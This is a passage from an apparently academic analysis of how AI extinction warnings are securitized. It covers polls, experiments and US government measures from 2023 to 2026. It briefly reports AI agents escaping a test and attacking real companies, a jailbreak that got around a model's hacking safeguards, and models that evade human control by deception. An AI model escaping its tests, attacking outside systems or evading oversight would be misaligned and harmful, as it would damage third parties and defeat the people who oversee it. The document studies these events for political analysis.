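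Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) did look at extinction in *AI going rogue?*, but without using securitization theory. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and marginal cases. At least two of the three read each paper, which is more checking than Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells or Jakaria describe. They concluded that the papers often compare AI with a human rival and make bold claims with little support, and seldom discuss politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies.

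If they are right, the academic literature on AI extinction describes the threat at length but gives little attention to who should act or with what authority. Such papers would supply only half of a securitizing move. The three researchers openly criticize the literature they reviewed and want attention moved to present harms, so a more sympathetic reader might well judge the same papers more favorably. They also note that blogs, books and commentary dominate this debate, but their method excludes all of these. The TIME article and "Situational Awareness," which probably reached more officials than most of the 81 papers, would not have qualified for their review.

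### Whether anybody was persuaded

Counting words and codes can show which frames people use, who uses them, and what they appear alongside. On these questions, the studies agree more than one would expect from their methods. Security agencies and large companies in the United States write mostly about the nation and its rivals, scientists' joint statements mostly about humanity, and the Chinese authorities mostly about the country and the regime. Comparing texts over time could also show a frame spreading from one group to another, but none of these studies has enough texts to do this well.

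None of these studies shows that an audience accepted the security claims. Under the 1998 definition, a securitizing move becomes a securitization only if its audience accepts it, and these researchers looked only at speakers' texts. If Congress had voted down the use of force in September 2001, a count of the words in Bush's speeches that month would have come out almost the same. Some of the researchers still write as though acceptance were established. Guo and Zhang begin by asking why AI governance differs so much between countries if all of them have successfully securitized AI, but their data cannot test that premise. They do warn that policy documents record what governments intend, which may differ from what officials enforce.

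*High vs. Low AGI* applies the theory more carefully and counts securitization as successful only if the public, legislatures or other relevant groups accept the claim of threat. It predicts that such claims will succeed most easily where people have no firsthand experience that might contradict them, and treats American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as one such success. But a government can restrict visas for many reasons, including trade policy and ordinary suspicion of foreigners, and the policy alone does not show which audience accepted which claim.

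Sometimes the audience's response to a warning is also on record. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues cite this as a sign that such warnings were already shaping policy. The speech shows that the wording had spread from scientists and company heads to one of the most powerful officials in Europe within four months, but not that she or the parliament had become more willing to accept the breaking of any rule. In the same speech she proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modeled on the one for climate change.

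## How the public and lawmakers respond to extinction warnings

Von der Leyen's audience could have been the European Parliament, national governments or the public, and scholars disagree about which of them would have to accept a securitizing move. Polls measure only public opinion, so they may not show whether the relevant audience was persuaded.

### Whose agreement counts

Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the Copenhagen scholars had attributed too much power to the word "security" itself. He held that a securitizing speech works only if it suits its audience and the circumstances, and that the speaker's power relative to the listeners also matters. By this reasoning, the same Center for AI Safety statement could fail in 2023 and succeed in 2026, because in the meantime AI agents had escaped a test and attacked real companies.

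Balzacq also separated the public's moral support from the formal support of the body with the legal power to decide. Paul Roe's *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (2008) applied this distinction to Tony Blair's case for invading Iraq. Roe argued that the public can support the claim that something is a security issue, but that parliament's support for extraordinary measures is more crucial. He divided securitization into identification, when an audience agrees that there is a threat, and mobilization, when it agrees to the response. A move can pass the first stage and fail the second. In early 2003, many people in Britain thought Saddam Hussein was dangerous but still opposed the war. Blair needed the support of the House of Commons, which voted for the war by 412 to 149.

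Wertman and Kaunert (2022) similarly distinguish a formal audience, which a state's own rules determine, from a political one. Rita Floyd rejects the idea that an audience has to approve. For her, it is enough that someone with the power to act does so and cites the threat as the reason. If she is right, polls are weak evidence of whether anyone has securitized AI, though they may still show what measures the public would tolerate.

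### How many people believe the warnings

Estimates of the share of Americans who believe AI threatens human survival range from about a quarter to nearly three quarters, depending on the question. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey of 2,064 adults that Public First, a London research firm, conducted for Politico from September 13 to 15. Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30.

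| Pollster and date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Public First, September 2026 | AI poses a significant or moderate risk of destroying humanity | 46% |
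| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 17 and 46 percent figures that people were still quoting in October both come from the Public First poll. The 46 percent combines 20 percent who called the risk significant with 26 percent who called it moderate. Adding the 17 percent gives the 63 percent that Politico reported as the share who think AI could destroy humanity. But someone who puts the chance at one in twenty might reasonably call that a moderate risk and would probably have answered "not likely" to The Argument's question. Quinnipiac asked about concern, which people can feel about an unlikely event.

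For the same reason, the table does not show that fear doubled over the summer. Quinnipiac repeated one question, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March, despite the attack on Hugging Face and a wave of warnings from inside the companies in between. Because the question covers only daily life, belief that AI could cause extinction may have changed differently.

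The order of questions seems to matter less. In 2023 YouGov responded to critics of an earlier poll by running a second one with 1,000 adult citizens. The new poll dropped a question about AI becoming more intelligent than humans and asked about a pause in research after the questions on extinction instead of before. The results were much the same.

Most voters who believe the warnings do not make AI a priority. Only 6 percent of The Argument's respondents put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. In an older survey by Rethink Priorities, about 4 percent named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. For Wæver, a security issue comes before every other, so most people who think extinction likely accept the claim without treating AI as a security issue. They may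 think they can do nothing about the danger, as Rendall suggested of nuclear war, or that it is far off.

People in other countries share this belief. In the same Politico poll, between 55 and 65 percent of respondents in each of six countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain) saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59 percent of 1,800 adults in a November online poll in Russia called fears of losing control of AI justified. Loss of control is a weaker claim than extinction, so the Russian figure is not comparable with the others.

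### What a warning changes

A poll cannot show whether the warnings caused the belief. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with three online experiments in 2024. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and the rest read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

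The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a 10-point scale it was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. These are small effects from a few minutes of reading. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect could come from reading any alarming news about AI.

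Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already does. They found no consistent evidence of such distraction. In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 on the 5-point scale, but this effect faded in the third. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a 10-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

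This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a respondent can rate every risk highly but a legislature has limited time and must choose which bill to debate first. The headlines also reported a danger without demanding exceptional measures, so the experiments tested extinction warnings, not securitizing moves. The second experiment did measure support for AI governance, but the article does not report the result.

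Longer exposure to warnings may change opinion more than brief exposure does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Estimates changed less among people who already knew the subject. But the attendees had chosen to come to a talk on AI risk and their estimates were already high, so the wider public may respond differently.

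A stronger sense of danger doesn't necessarily make people want new rules. In the four experiments of *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), describing an AI as autonomous did not increase support for policies, including bans on advanced AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilized people for long because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Their message tests found more concern about jobs, relationships and mental health. They published in November 2025, before the warnings of September 2026.

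### Wanting rules, with or without the fear

Support for regulation is broader than belief in the threat. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 13 percent want the standards but don't have that concern. Much of the support probably comes from other worries. When asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

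Fewer people support stronger measures. In the same poll, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Public First found that 48 percent supported a pause and 31 percent supported continuing, with Trump's 2024 voters split 44 to 40. YouGov's survey for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. An October AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent think AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

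Sears would ask how mentioning China affects this support. The answer depends on how pollsters word the question. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, most people rated American leadership as highly important on a scale from 0 to 10, but the question involved no trade-off. When Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) forced a choice, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar preference, but in a poll for a coalition of artists who want limits on AI. In the Politico poll, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should keep its lead even at some risk. The argument for keeping a national lead therefore appeals to many on the right, but it doesn't clearly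 persuade the public as a whole.

Few researchers have tested that account with random assignment. The closest experiment is in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 survey report for GovAI. They gave respondents different arguments about an arms race between the United States and China, and concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. The experiment predates ChatGPT and the current warnings about extinction.

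### Secrecy, emergency powers and force

In securitization theory, the outcome that matters is whether fear of extinction leads people to accept exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. A limited search found no experiment that measures how warnings about AI affect support for such measures, and none that compares extinction warnings with warnings about a foreign rival and arguments for ordinary regulation. The search therefore found no direct evidence for or against the claim that extinction warnings make the public accept exceptional measures.

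The closest findings are about measures that belong to normal politics. A legislature could impose a pause by statute, drastic as that sounds, just as it can keep a drug off the market until regulators have reviewed it. In 2025, the University of Maryland's CISSM asked 1,202 Americans about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. After reading arguments on both sides, 74 percent were in favor, down from 81 percent a year earlier. Enforcing a treaty on states that agreed to it is still normal politics, unlike the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed against states that never signed.

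*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) comes closer to the use of force. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for the study in January 2026. Those who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. People who think a technology is powerful may want their own army to have it, which would fit the view of AI as a national security issue better than the view of it as a threat to humanity. This is a correlation, however, and the question was about armies using AI, not about using force to stop it.

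Darren Davis and Brian Silver began surveying Americans about terrorism and civil liberties in November 2001. They found that people who felt more threatened were more willing to give up civil liberties, but that people who distrusted the government were less willing. An experiment on AI might find that trust matters as much. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which weakens those leaders as securitizing actors even when people share their fears. A useful experiment would give people different warnings and then ask whether the president may act without Congress, keep safety findings secret or order a strike on a foreign data center. It would also have to state the drawbacks of each measure, since people readily support protection that seems to have none.

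### What lawmakers ask for

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers survey waves from 2022 and 2023, but local officials don't vote on national emergency powers. The best available evidence on members of Congress is their public statements, and most members who speak about extinction already support strong action.

Several lawmakers have accepted the threat and asked for legislation. In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a bill that month to ban superintelligence, complained at a forum in Washington that the public had had "virtually no input" into decisions about AI. He used the danger to argue for more public control, the opposite of what securitization theory would lead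 us to expect. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, was a headline speaker at the same event, so this response is not confined to the left.

Representative Yassamin Ansari used language closer to Wæver's. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, she said in November that reining in the AI companies, pausing advanced development and banning superintelligence must be "our top priority in Congress." She put the issue ahead of all others, as a securitizing actor would, but she asked Congress to act itself rather than hand its powers to anyone else. In Roe's terms, these lawmakers have passed the stage of identification and are mobilizing to pass laws.

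## What governments did after the warnings, 2023 to 2026

The lawmakers who accept the extinction warnings want Congress to pass laws, but presidents, ministers and agencies have made most of the decisions so far. Between October 2023 and November 2026 they signed declarations, set up institutes, ordered reviews and, in one case, issued a directive that led a company to withdraw two models. Only a few of these acts broke with normal politics, and the officials behind them rarely gave extinction as the reason.

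### A test for exceptional measures

The 1998 book gives examples of exceptional measures but no rule for recognizing them. A workable test is to check whether a government keeps secret what it would normally publish, uses a statute written for war or emergencies, acts alone where it would normally need the legislature, compels a company to do or stop something, or uses force.

Each of these marks is a matter of degree. American presidents issue executive orders all the time, and food inspectors routinely compel companies to act. The Pentagon uses even the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry, some 300,000 times a year, mostly to move its orders ahead of other customers'. So a mark counts here only if the government treated AI differently from other commercial software. Much less would look exceptional if AI were compared with missile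 parts, whose makers are used to licenses and secrecy.

The test also cannot show whether a securitization succeeded. In the table below, "none" is evidence against success only under the stricter of the 1998 book's two standards, which requires emergency action.

| Date | Who acted | Threat named | What is in danger | Measure | Marks of the exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that evade human control | National security, the economy, public health | Duty to report on the largest models | Emergency statute, compulsion |
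| November 2023 | Britain, 27 other countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | People everywhere | Bletchley declaration | None |
| November 2024 | A commission that advises Congress | China reaching general AI first | The United States | Call for a program like the Manhattan Project | None; Congress did not act on it |
| February 2025 | British government | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Britain and its citizens | New name for the AI Safety Institute | None |
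| September to December 2025 | California and New York | Disasters, including loss of control | The public | Laws on disclosure and incident reports | None |
| November 2025 | President Trump | Losing a technology race | The United States | Genesis Mission | None |
| Early 2026 | Pentagon | Anthropic as a supplier | The armed forces | Ban on contractors' use of its products | Compulsion |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump | Cyberattacks, theft by adversaries | National security and infrastructure | Voluntary review of new models | Secrecy |
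| June 12, 2026 | Commerce Department | Foreign access to models with a possible flaw in their safeguards | National security | Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Compulsion, secrecy |
| September 23, 2026 | UN Security Council | Dangers that AI company heads described | Everyone | Briefing | None |
| September 25, 2026 | United States and China | AI incidents | Both countries | Incident channel and dialogue | None |
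| September 29, 2026 | Trump and technology companies | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, models that hack | Not stated | Voluntary accord on controls and audits | None |
| October 2026 | Trump | Falling behind adversaries | The United States | Super Intelligence Force | None so far |
| November 2026 | Justice Department | Foreign states, criminals, fraudsters | American leadership in AI | Task force for prosecutions | None |

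### From Bletchley to the Genesis Mission

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, addressed the extinction warnings more directly than almost any other head of government. In a speech on October 26, 2023, he quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence, but he also told his listeners not to lose sleep over it and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration did not mention extinction and imposed no duties. Companies agreed to let governments test their models, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

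At Bletchley, the great powers came close to what Sears thought necessary, an agreement among them that a technology endangers everybody. They agreed on the danger in general terms but took no extraordinary measures against it. In Roe's terms, this was identification without mobilization, although the declaration was so broad that a government could sign it while worrying mainly about fraud.

Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, went further. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government when they trained very large models, how they protected them and what their safety tests had found. The requirement applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, a threshold that no public model was known to have reached. The order's definition of such models included the dangers that they might help with biological weapons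 or cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. The danger of evading human control was the closest an American president's order came to the scenario in the extinction warnings.

Some Republican lawmakers objected that the Defense Production Act was for emergencies and that AI was not one. They had a point, since Congress never voted on the reporting requirement. But the use of that statute was the only exceptional thing about the requirement. Companies had to send in reports and could then release whatever models they liked. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists privacy, discrimination and lost jobs among the order's other subjects in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office.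 The Commerce Department had not yet finished the rule that would have made the reports regular.

By then officials were already writing more about rivals. In October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum telling agencies to strengthen national security with AI and to lead in making it safe, according to AGORA's summary, *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The next month the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its leading recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or surpass people at every kind of mental work, before China did. The proposal was a nearly complete securitizing move, with a rival, a deadline and a wartime precedent, but the commission can only advise, and Congress, the audience whose agreement it needed, did not set up the program.

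Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order described the mission as comparable in urgency and ambition, and directed the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' computers and data so that AI could speed up scientific research. A White House statement of September 2026 put the government's commitment at more than $5 billion. The mission otherwise has little in common with the Manhattan Project. Trump announced it publicly, and it depends on money that Congress appropriates, whereas most members of Congress who funded the atomic bomb did not know what the money was for.

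In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute could still ask companies for access but not require it, and its researchers kept studying how people might lose control of AI systems. Four months later the United States renamed its own institute and dropped "safety" from the title. These changes matter for studies that count words, because a government can rename a body from "safety" to "security" without changing its powers.

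State legislatures brought the danger of losing control of AI into American law. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including through a model that evades its developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier after companies lobbied against it. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature. The states handled the issue through normal politics, with hearings, lobbying, a veto and amendments. The European Union's AI Act, which also mentions loss of control, passed the European Parliament by 523 votes to 46.

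In December 2025 Trump ordered Attorney General Pam Bondi to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and she announced it in January. In October 2026 the Justice Department merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Lawsuits against states are ordinary politics, but the lawyers who bring them now belong to a task force that the department justifies mainly by the threat from foreign states and criminals.

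### The review order of June 2026

The Trump administration spent its first year removing rules on AI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a model called Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed officials in Washington, and the White House accepted some safety measures it had previously resisted.

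Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft of the order would have made government review of new models mandatory. A later draft made review voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign that version on May 21, with technology executives present, but called the event off. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that companies and investors had objected, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI.

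The order he signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to 30 days. The National Security Agency's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models," using a benchmark and a threshold that agencies develop in a classified process. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners, and may let officials help choose those partners. Under a separate clause, these provisions cannot be read as creating a mandatory license. The order refers to "external threats," theft by adversaries, and criminals who use AI to break into computers, but does not mention extinction or loss of control.

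PPC Land says Trump's new order follows the same logic as the Biden order he revoked, since both aim to let the government see powerful models before the public does. But the orders break with normal practice in different ways, because Biden's was public but compulsory, while Trump's is voluntary and partly secret. The Congressional Research Service also sees a shift in focus from the safety of AI systems themselves to their security against outside attack.

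The secrecy grew over the summer. Officials finished the rules for the review by the August 1 deadline, then briefed selected companies on them. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a developer without an invitation would have to decide whether to take part without having seen the terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the rules were still confidential in September, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. Sam Altman of OpenAI volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive." *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the rules.

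This secrecy is ordinary compared with other government tests of hacking ability, but unusual compared with regulation such as drug approval. Governments rarely publish the details of hacking tests, because attackers could learn from them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier testing agreements with the American standards agency did not provide for public results either. A drug regulator, however, tells everyone what a company must do to win approval, even though it keeps the company's formula confidential. The White House has disclosed neither the threshold nor the terms.

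### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models, his Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the directive covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and applied to every foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 that week as its first model of this strength for the general public. It turned off both models for all its customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the directive, and calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

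Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5* reports that the company reviewed a demonstration of the method and disputed its importance, saying it had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but the Commerce Department never published an explanation that outsiders could compare with the company's, even when it lifted the controls around the end of June, according to Zafar (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

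This measure has the strongest claim of any in the table to be exceptional. The government compelled a company, cited national security and did not disclose its reasons. The measure had a legal basis in an ordinary statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But that statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual requirements of public notice and court review, so in practice it provided little of the scrutiny that makes politics normal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The June 2 order had ruled out requiring approval.

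The government had already acted against the same company early in 2026, when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its products. The label followed a contract dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June. The Pentagon named the supplier itself as the threat. The label was unrelated to extinction or to Anthropic's warnings about AI, except that the same concern for safety had led the company to set the conditions the Pentagon rejected.

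Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, worried that the June order could let officials punish companies in conflict with the administration. If the quarrel explains the export controls, they are weak evidence of how governments respond to threats. The Commerce Department's reversal in less than three weeks counts against that explanation, as does the genuine technical worry about Fable 5, even if Anthropic thought it minor. But without published reasons, nobody outside the government can rule out the quarrel as the cause.

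### How officials answered the calls to slow down

Shortly before the directive, Anthropic publicly asked for a worldwide arrangement that would let governments pause dangerous AI. The employees' letter followed in July and Amodei's essay in September, and the Trump administration rejected the idea each time. Axios reported in September that Trump thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He told executives at a meeting on September 29 that the country had a "very big lead" over China and would keep it, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the warnings of existential risk alarmist and told the companies to police themselves.

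Vice President JD Vance had set out this position before the 2026 calls. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. In an interview three months later, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. He was weighing the danger against a rival's gain rather than denying it, which is how Sears expected claims about threats to the nation to prevail over claims about threats to humanity.

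The September 29 meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between Trump and the heads of the largest AI and technology companies. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) prints its four commitments. The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. RedState, a conservative site, complained that the accord sets no standard for the auditors to apply. Under one clause, companies should ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." This clause treats the AI system itself as a source of danger, which is unusual for a document Trump signed.

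On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence." Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order, which includes the phrase "limitless opportunities." The employees and Miotti had used "superintelligence" or similar ideas to describe a danger, but Trump used the word to promote the technology. A government that wanted the public to accept emergency measures would have little reason to present the technology this way.

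Days later he created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high," particularly because of adversaries, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force's charter is modest, although putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy looks like securitization. The charter leaves risk management mainly to industry and directs the Force to find ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Trump also told the Force to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the role of the federal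 government. Counting from the October 4 announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027, though the charter allows the work to run longer.

The Justice Department's task force, announced on November 5, has a narrower aim. Its founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), names "foreign state and state-sponsored actors," international criminal organizations and people engaged in fraud. One of the officials in charge did say that the department would press companies to keep safeguards over how their systems behave. The memorandum also calls for proposals for laws that avoid burdensome regulation. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the technology companies. Bills that would require tests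 before release were already before the old Congress.

Abroad, governments went no further than talks. On September 23, 2026, according to the Associated Press, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, which could lawfully authorize the strikes Yudkowsky proposed. The briefing was not binding, and the United States, Russia or China could veto any binding resolution. On September 25, after Trump had met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios. The two governments used different names for it, and China's statement kept the word "AI." The nearest precedent is the teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That link was useful, ordinary diplomacy between rivals that went on arming.

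### Rivals, cyberattacks and extinction

The hypothesis was that claims about rivals and cyberattacks did more than extinction warnings to move governments to exceptional measures, and it is about half right. No government in the table justified an exceptional measure by saying that AI might kill everyone. Biden's reporting duty came closest, but evading human control was only one of the dangers it named. When officials spoke of catastrophe for people in general, as at Bletchley and in California, they chose declarations and ordinary statutes.

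Claims about cyberattack fit the hypothesis well. The secret threshold and the directive on Fable 5 both rested on the fear that somebody would use a model to break into computers. As the 1998 book would predict, hacking had an advantage as a justification because officials already regarded it as a threat and had agencies to deal with it.

Claims about China supported a large research program and a commission's advice to build general AI quickly, but neither produced a measure that broke the rules. The argument about China also made officials more lenient when deciding how to review American companies. It led Trump to cancel the May signing, and the version he later accepted gave the government a third as much time. Fear of a rival therefore made it easier to restrict foreigners but harder to restrict American developers. The companies had used the argument this way in their comments on the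 2025 AI plan, and by 2026 the president was using it too.

The stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of what officials believed. Export controls, classification and the Defense Production Act all require a reason connected with national security or defense. An official who privately feared extinction and wanted to stop a model quickly would have had to write about hackers or foreign nationals, because no federal statute lets an agency halt a model on the ground that it might cause human extinction. The record could therefore understate how much extinction warnings mattered in meetings. Nothing in the public record suggests that this happened in June 2026, but the record would not show a motive that officials had reason to leave out.

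There are also few cases. Apart from Biden's order, one administration took all three exceptional measures within about six months, and it imposed two of them on the same company. Including the Chinese government's compulsory reviews of AI models would add many more cases of compulsion, but nearly all of them concern political order rather than extinction, and they would be hard to classify because compulsion is normal politics in China.

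### Incidents or speeches

Another explanation for 2026 is that events persuaded the administration and speeches had little effect. The timing supports this. Three years of extinction warnings, from the 2023 statement onward, produced a summit, a reporting duty that Trump canceled, and some state laws. But Trump signed a review order two months after Mythos appeared. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's account, credits Mythos and a similar OpenAI model with "effectively reshaping" the administration's policy. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into other companies' systems, which probably also influenced the accord's clause about hacking.

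But Washington was reacting to Mythos's demonstrated abilities and to the company's announcement that it was holding the model back, not to an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had used Mythos to attack a power grid. The announcement was a claim about danger from a speaker with unusual authority, and the company also had a commercial interest in seeming to have built something formidable. Events and speech are hard to separate here because most officials learned what the model could do from the people warning about it.

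If the seriousness of an incident decided the response, the attack on Hugging Face should have led to the harshest measure, because AI agents had escaped their test and done real damage to outsiders. Instead, it led to a voluntary accord more than two months later, while the demonstration with Fable 5, which according to Anthropic had turned up a few known bugs, led to a compulsory order within days. Officials could describe the danger in the demonstration as foreigners with access to a powerful tool, whereas the danger in the attack came from an American company's own software, with no adversary behind it.

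That comparison suggests that officials respond more to the kind of threat they can see in an event than to the event itself. It is only one pair of cases, though, and other differences between them could explain the contrast. OpenAI had no dispute with the Pentagon. Export control law covers foreign access to a model, but no federal statute lets an agency stop a developer whose agents misbehave during training. The administration may also have learned in June that halting a popular product angers customers.

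A serious incident involving an American model, no foreign user and a company on good terms with the White House would distinguish between these explanations if Congress had already given some agency the power to halt training. If officials then used that power, the lack of a statute would explain the mild response of September better than the lack of an enemy.

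## Who gains authority when AI is treated as a threat to survival

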